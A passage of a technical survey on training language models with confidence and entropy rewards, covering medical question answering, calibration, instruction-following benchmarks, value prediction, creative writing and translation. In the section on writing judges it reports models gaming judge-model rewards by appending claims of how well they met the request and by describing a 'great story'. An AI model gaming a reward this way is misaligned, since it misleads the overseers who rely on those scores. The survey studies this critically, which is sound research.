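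### Entropy methods on medical images

The most direct medical evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *Med-Evo* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with several baselines that need no labels. One baseline, EM-INF (Agarwal and colleagues), lowers entropy during generation without training the model. Another, TTRV, trains the model with a reward that combines entropy with how often an answer appears among the samples. The table gives percent accuracy on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions.

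| Model and test set | Before | EM-INF | TTRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, SLAKE | 68.7 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, VQA-Rad | 68.5 | 67.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, VQA-Med | 56.9 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| MedVLM-R1, SLAKE | 61.4 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| MedVLM-R1, VQA-Rad | 49.0 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| MedVLM-R1, VQA-Med | 44.0 | 46.8 | 45.0 |

Both methods made the general-purpose Qwen model worse on all three sets and the medically trained MedVLM-R1 better. However, the test sets are small. The printed percentages are consistent with 355, 251 and 109 closed questions, so EM-INF's loss on VQA-Med would be a single question. TTRV's losses of 18 questions on SLAKE and 15 on VQA-Rad are harder to dismiss, as are MedVLM-R1's gains of 24 to 26 questions on the same two sets.

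MedVLM-R1 gained from lower entropy during generation, and training added almost nothing more. The better answers were probably already its most likely ones, and random sampling had sometimes replaced them with worse ones. TTRV's losses on the Qwen model cannot be attributed to entropy alone, because its reward also includes answer frequency.

### Majority voting on medical questions

Majority voting has been tested more fully. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the unlabelled test questions of several medical benchmarks, with 32 responses per question. The benchmarks included the exam questions of MedQA and MedMCQA and the diagnostic cases of DDXPlus. According to *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, scores on MedQA are saturated for the best models, so results like these matter mainly for smaller ones.

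Average accuracy across the medical benchmarks rose modestly, from 63.5% to 67.1%, although the abstract says that the method "collapses" on medical questions. The largest improvement was on DDXPlus (69.5% to 76.1%) and the smallest was on MedMCQA (55.6% to 57.3%). The majority vote over 16 answers did not improve. After training, it was right 68.3% of the time, only slightly more often than a single answer, as expected from sharpening.

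Fan and colleagues argue that voting is riskier with multiple-choice questions because wrong answers coincide more often. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong. With free-form answers, three might answer 12 while the other five each give a different number. The vote then rewards three wrong responses but correctly gives nothing to the other five. With four options, six might choose B and two C, so the vote rewards six wrong responses.

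To test this, the group used the same model and training procedure on free-form and four-option versions of the same AMC mathematics problems. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed. The rewards were right more often than the majority answer, by 0.246 with free-form answers but by only 0.001 with four options. Subject matter cannot explain this difference, because the problems were identical.

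A confident wrong answer can earn a high confidence reward even if no other response agrees with it, so confidence rewards lack the protection that free-form answers give to voting.

Xu and colleagues found that majority voting gave mixed results on medical images. It raised the Qwen model's accuracy on SLAKE from 68.7% to 72.7% but slightly lowered it on VQA-Rad and VQA-Med. MedVLM-R1 gained about ten points on SLAKE and eight on VQA-Rad but lost 5.5 on VQA-Med.

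Fan and colleagues got much better results with an external medical model that scores each reasoning step. Using the lowest step score as the reward brought the Llama model to 74.0%. The method doesn't need answers to the test questions, but the scoring model has to be trained separately.

### How far to trust confidence on clinical questions

The case for a confidence reward in medicine depends on confident answers being right more often. *CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of six existing medical image models on three benchmarks and found expected calibration errors (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.18 to 0.59. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, MedVLM-R1 was right 38.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.587. It must have been far too confident on many questions, because at that accuracy underconfidence alone could produce an ECE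 of at most 0.387.

The reward can still be useful when a model is poorly calibrated. A constant excess of confidence cancels out within GRPO's groups, so the reward helps as long as correct responses score higher than wrong ones. MedVLM-R1 itself improved when Xu and colleagues reduced its entropy. ECE doesn't measure whether confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question, which would be a more relevant test.

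Overconfidence can be hard to train away. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), researchers rewarded Qwen3-14B-Instruct for answering trivia questions correctly and for stating an accurate level of confidence. Over 437 updates, its average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy moved between 0.69 and 0.81. A correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one in roughly 67% to 75% of comparisons. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, and a model's stated confidence may differ from its token probabilities, which confidence rewards use.

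### Format failures in medical tests

Medical benchmarks are as sensitive to formatting as the others. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions, and it averaged 13.4%. A prompt with instructions for reasoning and answer format raised the average to 31.2%. When they made the questions open-ended and had another model judge the answers, Qwen scored 43.2% without the reasoning prompt, so its first score evidently greatly understated its medical knowledge.

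Training the same model with correct multiple-choice answers brought it to 39.3%, so the prompt alone accounted for about two thirds of that improvement. A confidence reward could produce a similar rise without making any medical judgment more accurate.

### The harm of confident mistakes

A clinician might check a model's diagnosis by asking the question three times, since inconsistent answers are a warning that it may be wrong. If the model gives the same wrong diagnosis 60% of the time, three independent attempts all produce it in 22% of cases. After sharpening raises that rate to 88.5%, all three produce it in 69% of cases, so the check would usually not reveal the mistake.

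People may also follow such advice against their own judgment. Taveekitworachai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians shown an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia became more likely to adopt it, even when it contradicted their initial view. Taveekitworachai and colleagues propose that medical models give ranked lists of possible answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct answer 49.2% of the time when limited to one answer, but included it in 68.5% of its lists, which averaged 3.4 items. A longer list has more chances to be right, but it also keeps alternatives that sharpening would tend to remove.

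### Rewarding confidence only when the answer is right

Du and colleagues designed CARE to reduce misplaced confidence. It adds a term to GRPO's correctness and format rewards that depends on C, the average probability of the answer tokens. For a question with a simple right or wrong answer, the term is

+C if the answer is correct, and −0.5 · C if it is wrong

With C = 0.9, a correct answer gains 0.9 and a wrong one loses 0.45, whereas an ordinary confidence reward would give both the same score. However, CARE needs the correct answer to every training question, so it loses the main advantage of confidence rewards.

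CARE, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, had higher accuracy and lower ECE than the six other medical models on all three benchmarks. On SLAKE, it reached 87.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.115, against 81.9% and 0.181 for the model with the next-lowest ECE. But Du and colleagues did not report a run without the confidence term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

The formula also does not reward honest uncertainty. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected value of the term is

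C · [q − 0.5 · (1 − q)] = C · (1.5q − 0.5)

which increases with C whenever q is above one third. A model that is right 40% of the time would therefore earn most by being completely confident.

The results fit this analysis. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. On SLAKE's open questions, accuracy rose from 0.513 to 0.881 during training while ECE fell from 0.456 to 0.112, so their sum went from 0.97 to 0.99. Du and colleagues also report that confidence rose during training. ECE probably fell mainly because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already close to 100%. On PathVQA's open questions, where the score reached only 0.421, ECE was still 0.561.

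## Do the gains reach instruction following and value judgments?

Training base models on mathematics with a self-certainty reward improves their chat answers, as rated by a judge model, but hardly changes how often they meet explicit constraints such as a word limit. The evidence on value judgments comes from one small test, in which entropy rewards brought almost no improvement.

### What the two benchmarks measure

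AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests of the kind people type into a chatbot. For each request, a judge model compares the tested model's response with one from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and picks the better one. The score is the tested model's win rate, so 50% would mean that the judge rated the two models equally overall. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Judge models tend to favour long responses, so the benchmark applies a correction. In simplified form, it fits the regression

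P(win) = σ(a + b · L + c · D)

where σ is the logistic function, L is a scaled difference in length between the two responses, and D is the difficulty of the request. The software then sets L to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities. This matters here because Qwen2.5-3B's responses grew much longer during self-certainty training. The correction does not remove a judge's other tastes, such as a liking for headings or for an assured tone.

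IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a required closing phrase. It doesn't measure the quality of the content, so a false or dull answer passes if it meets the constraints. Some studies count a prompt as passed only if the response meets every constraint, while others score each constraint separately, which makes scores hard to compare between studies.

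The standard error is about one point for a score of 10% on AlpacaEval and about two points for a score of 50% on IFEval.

### AlpacaEval after training on mathematics

The table gives length-controlled win rates, in percent, for the models that Zhao and colleagues trained on MATH.

| Starting model | Before | Self-certainty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.10 | 4.28 | 4.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.72 | 7.10 | 6.91 |
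| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.46 | 12.76 | 8.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.51 | 20.57 | 17.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.22 | 40.11 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.07 | 12.41 | 13.62 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 6.51 | 7.60 | 7.38 |

The larger Qwen models improved by far more than chance would explain, but the difference between self-certainty and GRPO is clearly larger than chance only on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that self-certainty beat GRPO on the 1.5B and 3B models, but its lead on the 3B model is 0.19 points, or one or two of the 805 requests. Majority voting brought the 3B model to 6.17, so most of its improvement did not depend on which of the three rewards it received.

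Llama and OLMo-2 were already instruction-trained, and they gained little more than one point each. On Llama, GRPO did slightly better than self-certainty.

Training on code raised the score on this benchmark much less. After self-certainty training on Codeforces problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 4.16, barely above its starting score, although it did as well on the two code benchmarks as the model trained on MATH. The more cautious settings of the Codeforces run may have kept the model closer to its original behaviour. Another possible reason is that a worked mathematics solution includes explanation in ordinary sentences, so it resembles a good chat answer more than a program does.

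### Explicit constraints

Two other groups tested self-certainty with IFEval instead of AlpacaEval. The first three rows of the table come from Wen and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Co-rewarding. Scores are in percent.

| Starting model | Training problems | Before | Self-certainty | Token entropy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 28.3 | 29.1 | – | 29.9 |
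| Qwen2.5-3B | CodeContests | 28.3 | 30.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 35.9 | 34.9 | – | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | 46.4 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO-14k | 46.4 | 45.6 | 48.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | 50.9 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO-14k | 50.9 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 57.3 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO-14k | 57.3 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 53.1 |

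The two groups agree about the Qwen models. Self-certainty changed the models' scores by −1.0 to +1.7 points, which is within the noise, and GRPO had little more effect. Token entropy gave the largest gain of any confidence reward, four points on Qwen3-4B-Base, but the gain fell to less than two points when the same model was trained on a different set of mathematics problems.

Llama got worse in every run. The losses under the two confidence rewards were small, between 1.5 and 2.8 points, and any one of them could be due to chance. The model lost almost ten points with GRPO on MATH and more than nine with majority voting on the same problems. Those two methods also improved Llama's mathematics the most, raising its MATH500 accuracy from 39.2% to about 47%, compared with 43.4% for both confidence rewards. Confidence rewards may therefore have done less damage simply because they changed the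 model less.

Co-rewarding refines majority voting by taking the votes from a reworded question or from a slowly updated copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues write that it preserves instruction following, which is true of the Qwen models but not of Llama, whose score fell from 57.3% to between 46.4% and 53.0%, depending on the version of Co-rewarding. One variant raised Qwen3-8B-Base to 60.7% after training on MATH, but the same variant reached only 53.3% after training on DAPO-14k.

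A steady IFEval score does not rule out losses elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with self-certainty, its accuracy on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro fell from 36.9% to 24.5%, while GRPO raised it to 38.2%. Zhao and colleagues had found almost no change in this accuracy with the same model and reward. A 12-point loss is too large to be sampling noise, so the two studies must have trained or tested the model differently.

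### Following instructions or just finishing the answer?

Zhao and colleagues describe their AlpacaEval results as robust gains in instruction adherence. But the flat IFEval scores suggest that the base models mainly learned to answer a chat message readably and then stop. The contrast is clearest for Qwen2.5-7B. After self-certainty training on MATH, its AlpacaEval score nearly tripled in one study, while its IFEval score fell by a point in another study that used the same training software.

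A base model has learned to continue text, so it may not stop when it has answered a request. If asked for a packing list, it might write a good one and then add an unrelated question and answer. A judge would probably mark down the whole response. Self-certainty training sharply reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's repetitive gibberish and shortened its responses. Qwen2.5-7B tended to move on to another problem, so learning to stop could also have improved its scores a lot.

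Prabhudesai and colleagues explain some of the largest gains in mathematics in a similar way. They attribute the near-zero starting scores of certain Qwen2.5-Math models to trouble following instructions, which left a lot of room for entropy minimization to raise those scores. "Following instructions" here means little more than giving an answer that the grading software can find.

The small AlpacaEval gains of Llama and OLMo-2 fit this reading, since both models could already hold a conversation. Qwen3-14B fits less well. It already won 29% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, so it must usually have given readable answers, yet it gained another 11 points. However, its large gain on GSM8K is hard to explain unless it often failed to present its answers properly before training. Better explanations may also have contributed to the AlpacaEval gain, because a habit of setting out the steps would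 please a judge without making the model more likely to follow an instruction such as avoiding commas.

IFEval is also less sensitive to answers that run on too long. Extra text can help a response reach a minimum length or include a required word, though it can also break a rule about how the response must end. Counting how many AlpacaEval responses stop at the right place before and after training would separate the two explanations more directly. Giving the untrained model a few examples of finished conversations in its prompt would do so too.

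All of these experiments test cross-domain transfer, because the models trained on mathematics or code. In-domain training on constrained requests might not work much better, because a confidence reward averages over the whole response and the tokens that break a rule are often the most predictable ones. For example, if a model has to write without commas, the most probable token after "However" is still a comma, and a response that includes it can earn a higher reward than an awkward sentence that avoids it.

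### How far random rewards move the scores

Some of the improvement may come from training of almost any kind. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* by training Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO on 10,000 open-ended instructions and giving each response a random reward between 0 and 1. They also fine-tuned the same base models on 10,000 written responses to the same prompts. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of Alibaba's instruct models. Arena-Hard is another test scored by a judge model, and FollowBench measures how often a response meets all of several constraints.

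| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, none | 0.8 | 6.5 | 22.0 | 12.4 |
| 3B, random reward | 3.7 | 3.6 | 25.7 | 16.1 |
| 3B, written responses | 22.0 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 45.0 |
| 3B, official instruct model | 17.0 | 19.3 | 54.9 | 47.5 |
| 7B, none | 2.1 | 8.9 | 24.7 | 14.9 |
| 7B, random reward | 4.5 | 7.8 | 28.3 | 15.0 |
| 7B, written responses | 30.0 | 53.2 | 42.3 | 47.5 |
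| 7B, official instruct model | 35.6 | 37.1 | 69.7 | 53.8 |

Random rewards raised AlpacaEval scores by 2.9 points on the 3B model and 2.4 on the 7B model. Self-certainty raised them by 3.4 points on Qwen2.5-3B, barely more than random rewards did, and by 8.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B, which is much more. On IFEval, random rewards added 3.7 and 3.6 points, more than self-certainty added to any model in the earlier table.

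These comparisons are rough because the random-reward runs used open-ended instructions instead of mathematics problems, and the two groups measured different starting scores for the same models. The effect of random rewards was also inconsistent. Arena-Hard scores fell on both models, but MATH accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.7% on the 3B model, about the same gain as Jiang and colleagues achieved with a learned reward model. On the 7B model, MATH accuracy fell by about a point.

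A random reward favours no response on average, so it is not obvious why it would help. One possible explanation is that GRPO's clipping affects probable and improbable tokens differently, which could cause weak sharpening.

Ordinary instruction training achieves much more than either random or confidence rewards. Training on ten thousand written responses brought the 7B model to 30.0% on AlpacaEval, and the official instruct version scored 69.7% on IFEval. Models of this size can therefore score much higher on IFEval than the confidence-trained Qwen2.5 models did. Jiang and colleagues also tested a reward based on token probabilities, but it is calculated from the probability of a reference answer, so every prompt needs one.

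### Predicting what a person values

Agarwal and colleagues included a test on human values to find out where entropy minimization stops working. The task, individualistic value reasoning, uses real people's answers to the World Values Survey. The model reads statements that reflect one person's views and predicts whether that person would agree with a new one. The task is difficult even for much larger models, and leading models of 2024 were right only about 55% to 65% of the time.

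Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy was 65.9% before training. It rose to 66.0% with either direct entropy minimization or the token entropy reward, and to 66.3% with the trajectory entropy reward, a gain of at most 0.4 points.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model learned coarse generalizations about people's values in pretraining, and that these do not fit many individuals. Its confidence then reflects those generalizations instead of the person described in the prompt, so rewarding confidence cannot correct the mistake. They conclude that entropy minimization is less suitable for aligning models with human values.

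That explanation is plausible, but one model and one dataset cannot establish it. Sharpening would also leave accuracy unchanged if the model already gave its most likely answer almost every time. The reported comparison doesn't include a score for a model trained on people's actual answers, which would show how much room there was for improvement.

Even a gain in accuracy could be misleading on this kind of task. Suppose that ten people have given the same answers, and seven of them would agree with a new statement. A model that predicts agreement with a probability of 0.7 is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If sharpening makes it predict agreement every time, its accuracy rises to 70% because it no longer allows for the minority, and it is now wrong about all three people who disagree.

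### Confidence about a sum and about a contested judgment

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) stresses that entropy minimization is informative only if confidence correlates with correctness on the particular task.

Arithmetic often meets this condition. A model can calculate 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 or as 240 + 168, and both give 408. Slips tend to produce different wrong answers, so when most of the probability falls on one result, that is some evidence that the result is right. However, a model can be just as certain of a mistake it makes systematically.

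Whether it is acceptable to break a promise in order to help a friend is a different kind of question. Careful people reason their way to opposite answers, so a model's attempts may agree because one view was common in the training text, or because human raters rewarded it in later training, rather than because several lines of reasoning led to the same truth. The model might be well calibrated about what most people would say and still provide no evidence about what is right.

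Developers can also check whether confidence tracks correctness in arithmetic by comparing the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to problems with known answers. For contested judgments, they can only compare the model with human raters, who disagree with one another. If training made the model more certain of a view that many people reject, the reward would rise just as it does when a model becomes more certain of a correct sum.

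## Can confidence rewards improve creative and long-form writing?

Confidence rewards have slightly improved scores on writing benchmarks graded by judge models, but only for models first trained on thousands of examples of good writing. The experiments did not involve human readers or measure whether a model's texts became more alike. In translation and summarization, rewarding low entropy helped some models and badly damaged others.

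### Triviality bias

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They rewarded a model for the average log-probability of the tokens in its text, as in the trajectory entropy reward, but used a frozen copy of the starting model to calculate the probabilities.

They argue that such a reward pushes a model toward stock phrases. If the frozen model gives token v the probability p(v), and the model in training chooses it with probability q(v), the expected reward for one step is

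Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

This is a weighted average of the log p(v) values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The best q therefore puts all its probability on the most probable token.

Suppose a story begins "The old house was", and the frozen model continues with "quiet" (probability 0.5), "empty" (0.3) or "humming" (0.2). If the reward is the natural log of the chosen word's probability, choosing words at these rates earns −1.03 on average, while always choosing "quiet" earns −0.69. Wang and colleagues call this preference for common wording "triviality bias".

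The argument describes the optimum, which training may never reach. With a KL penalty, the optimum is a sharpened version of the starting distribution instead of a single token, although the coefficient in these experiments was only 0.001. The argument also considers each token separately, but an unusual word can make the following words easier to predict, so always choosing the most probable token doesn't necessarily produce the most probable text.

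### The plain reward on writing benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used the datasets DeepWriting (20,000 varied writing samples) and LongWriter (6,000 long texts). They fine-tuned a model on half of a dataset and took the prompts for reinforcement learning from the other half. Training lasted 1,000 updates, with eight responses of up to 8,000 tokens for each prompt. They also trained two existing writing models, DeepWriter-8B and LongWriter-8B.

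Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the results on LongBench-Write, a test of very long texts, and on WritingBench, which covers six domains of writing. GPT-4o judged the results on two parts of HelloBench, open-ended questions and creative text generation. Each score in the table is an average of three runs. "Corrected" refers to a modified reward explained in the next subsection.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | Plain reward | Corrected reward | DeepWriter-8B | Plain reward | Corrected reward |
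|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Write | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| HelloBench, questions | 73.7 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
| HelloBench, text generation | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| Academic and Engineering | 69.7 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Finance and Business | 69.8 | 70.9 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Politics and Law | 67.9 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
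| Literature and Arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 74.2 |
| Education | 71.3 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 76.7 |
| Advertising and Marketing | 66.3 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 75.2 |

The plain reward raised all but two of these 18 scores, and all nine of LongWriter-8B's. The exceptions were text generation on the Qwen model (85.8 to 84.7) and Literature and Arts on DeepWriter-8B (70.6 to 69.6). Both tests involve creative writing, where triviality bias should do the most harm. But the losses are about one point, the published tables don't report the spread between runs, and Literature and Arts improved on the other two models.

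Fine-tuning improved the Qwen model's scores far more than the plain reward did. It raised the model's average across the six WritingBench domains from 57.7 to 68.0, and the plain reward then added two points. LongWriter-8B started much lower and gained more from the plain reward, which raised its average from 53.0 to 60.4.

Some of the gain may come from length, since both the reward and the judges tend to favour longer responses. In the sample texts, Wang and colleagues noticed that the plain reward could make responses wordier and more repetitive. The runs did not collapse, although a frozen self-certainty reward had caused a collapse in mathematics.

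### A correction for predictable words

To counter triviality bias, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for words that are typical of good writing. Let p be a token's probability under the writing-tuned model and b its probability under the same model before fine-tuning. The corrected reward for the token is

log p + k · (1 − p)^λ · log(p/b)

with k = 3 and λ = 2. The first term is the plain confidence reward. The log-ratio is positive if fine-tuning made the token more probable and negative if it made the token less probable. The weight (1 − p)^λ shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1, so nearly certain tokens receive almost no correction. The software also adds 0.00001 to both probabilities in the ratio, which prevents extreme values when b is close to zero.

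Suppose fine-tuning raised a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.2. Its new log-probability is −1.609, the weight is 0.8² = 0.64, and the log-ratio is log 4 = 1.386. The reward is −1.609 + 3 × 0.64 × 1.386 = 1.05. The table compares this word with two others.

| | Before fine-tuning | After | Plain reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word that good writing made more probable | 0.05 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.05 |
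| Word that good writing made less probable | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −2.94 |
| Nearly certain word | 0.85 | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.10 |

The plain reward favours the nearly certain word, whereas the corrected reward favours the word that fine-tuning promoted.

The one-step argument also applies to the corrected reward. Both models are frozen, so each token's reward in a given context is fixed. The optimum is therefore still to choose the same token in every story that reaches that context, though that token may be a more distinctive word.

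Wang and colleagues offer a derivation to show that the corrected reward favours diversity, by which they mean variation in confidence from token to token within a text, not variety between texts. The derivation also replaces the log-ratio with its absolute value, so it treats even a word that fine-tuning made less probable as earning a bonus.

The corrected reward scored higher than the plain one in 25 of 27 comparisons across the three models, though by less than a point in 11 of those 25. The largest difference was on DeepWriter-8B in Literature and Arts, where the corrected reward scored 74.2 and the plain one 69.6. The size of the correction mattered, since with k = 1 and λ = 1 the Qwen model did worse on six of the nine scores than with no correction. Wang and colleagues chose k = 3 and λ = 2 because these values scored best on the same benchmarks, so the final results are probably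 slightly too high.

The correction also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average in mathematics from 48.9 to 50.2, a gain similar to the Qwen model's rise from 70.0 to 71.5 on WritingBench. One would expect a clearly larger gain in writing if the correction worked mainly by removing a bias that harms writing.

### Does confidence identify good sentences?

Wang and colleagues tested the two rewards on 10,000 texts generated by the fine-tuned model. Three judge models chose at least five outstanding sentences in each text. The plain reward averaged −1.11 on these sentences and −1.08 on the rest, so the model was no more confident in the outstanding sentences. The corrected reward was higher on the outstanding sentences, averaging −0.80 compared with −0.93 on the rest.

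They then selected the same number of sentences by reward alone. The plain reward recovered 20.7% of the judges' choices, and the corrected reward recovered 35.8%. In one published example, the judges chose five of 19 lines, so random selection would have recovered about 26% of their choices. Random selection would recover a smaller share in longer texts, but the plain reward may have done no better than chance.

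That result may be consistent with the benchmark gains, because training compares whole responses to the same prompt. A model might be less confident throughout a rambling or off-topic response, even if it is no more confident in a good sentence than in a dull one.

### How much supervision does the method use?

Wang and colleagues say they achieved their improvements "without external supervision". No judge scores the responses during reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuning stage needs thousands of texts that someone has selected as good writing, and these texts determine which words earn the bonus.

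*Beyond Imitation* (2025) supports this reading with a mathematical argument that fine-tuning on demonstrations implicitly teaches a model a reward for each token. The log-ratio then works as a reward model learned from the writing samples. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of ratio as their only reward and described the method as alignment from demonstrations. It raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 9.0% after fine-tuning to 12.5%, while extended fine-tuning reached 9.8%.

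In the study by Wang and colleagues, the correction did not work by itself. The table shows the Qwen model's results when they removed parts of the method.

| Version | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, text generation | Literature and Arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 83.1 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
| Full method | 86.3 | 86.4 | 67.8 |
| Plain confidence reward | 84.5 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Correction only | 76.2 | 72.0 | 60.1 |
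| Correction without the weight | 81.5 | 79.1 | 62.7 |
| No reference texts | 85.7 | 85.6 | 66.6 |

With only the correction, the model scored worse than the fine-tuned model on all nine benchmarks, so the plain confidence term seems to keep the text coherent. Removing the weight also lowered these three scores below the fine-tuned model's, possibly because fine-tuning teaches habits as well as good style. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a stock transition from 0.5 to 0.95, the unweighted correction would add 1.93 to the reward each time the phrase appeared. The weight would reduce this to 0.005.

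The last row of the table covers a second form of supervision, in which Wang and colleagues added the dataset's own text to each prompt's group of eight responses before calculating advantages. They explain that a good reference raises the group's average, so trivial responses fall below it. This is true only if the reference scores higher than the model's responses, and text from another source can easily have a lower log-probability. If eight responses each score −1.0 and the reference scores −1.5, all eight receive an advantage of 0.35, so training reinforces them all.

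The reference texts made little difference. Removing them lowered the full method's score by 2.9 points on HelloBench's questions and by 1.2 points or less on every other benchmark. But the plain-reward runs also used reference texts, so the study did not test a confidence reward without any reference text. It also did not include a model fine-tuned on the whole dataset, which would be a fairer baseline because the reinforcement learning used texts from the second half.

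### Do the texts stay varied?

The main evidence on variety is token entropy, which Wang and colleagues tracked during training. It fell steadily with the plain reward, but fell more slowly and stayed higher throughout with the corrected reward, in both writing and mathematics.

Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, which is only loosely related to variety between stories. A model could give similar probabilities to "dark", "stormy" and "moonless" at the start of every story and still begin each one at night in bad weather. Its entropy would be fairly high, but a reader of ten such stories would notice the repetition. Measuring variety would require generating several texts for each prompt and comparing their plots, openings and wording. Wang and colleagues cite NoveltyBench, a benchmark of humanlike diversity, but report no scores on it.

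The judge models cannot fill this gap because they score texts individually. If a model opens a hundred stories with the smell of rain, a judge scoring one story at a time may rate each opening highly. Average scores could therefore rise while the stories become nearly interchangeable.

*StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models and judge models perform poorly on story preferences and tend to favour the more fluent story. Predictable text is usually fluent, so a judge might reward the triviality bias that confidence training creates instead of detecting it. Presentation order also affects scores. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first of two responses the higher score about 60% of the time.

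These weaknesses are more serious when the judge supplies the reward. Jia and colleagues describe models that learned to append long explanations of how well their response met the request, even when it did not. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), small models learned storytelling from a teacher model's scores, and one model's top-rated story got its high score by describing a "great story". Confidence rewards have the advantage of not using a judge that can be gamed this way. But entropy per word had no substantial correlation with the teacher's scores in the same experiment, which is a reason to doubt that low entropy indicates a good story.

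### Translation and summaries

Translation is a harder test because researchers can compare the output with a human translation. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each input from six models. They treated the response with the lowest trajectory entropy as better and the one with the highest as worse, then trained the model directly on these pairs. Their own method instead favours the response closest in meaning to the others, as measured by a small separate model.

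The table gives BLEU scores averaged over translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Starting model | Before | Low entropy | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.1 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3B | 7.1 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 18.2 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.9 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
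| Llama 8B | 21.9 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Training for low entropy improved the four smaller models on average and harmed the two largest. The damage varied widely between languages. Llama 8B's score fell from 20.2 to zero on German but only from 24.3 to 22.4 on French. When Jiang and colleagues instead used trajectory entropy as a GRPO reward, the results fluctuated noticeably between runs, so the difference between smaller and larger models may not be reliable.

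Results on summarization were also mixed. On news articles, the 1.5B Qwen model's score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 13.5 to 1.6. On medical abstracts, all three Llama models gained on ROUGE-L but lost on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning. For the 8B model, ROUGE-L rose from 29.5 to 33.9 while BLEURT fell from 53.7 to 51.6. Low-entropy summaries may reuse more of the expected words while conveying less of the content.

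### Long answers with a reference text

Other groups measure confidence on a reference text, giving a higher reward when the model's reasoning makes a known good answer more probable. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) examined this signal on a task in which the model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In one example, averaging the log-probabilities of the reference tokens ranked an attempt in which the model gave up above one that largely solved the problem. Only three of those tokens depended noticeably on the reasoning, and the others outweighed them in the average.

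In their long-form datasets, typically only 2 to 3% of the reference tokens were informative in this way. If the other tokens vary independently, the informative ones' influence on GRPO's advantages shrinks with the square root of the answer's length, so making an answer four times as long halves that influence. Averaging confidence over the model's own text probably dilutes the effect of a decisive plot turn in the same way, as it does for a decisive symbol in a program.

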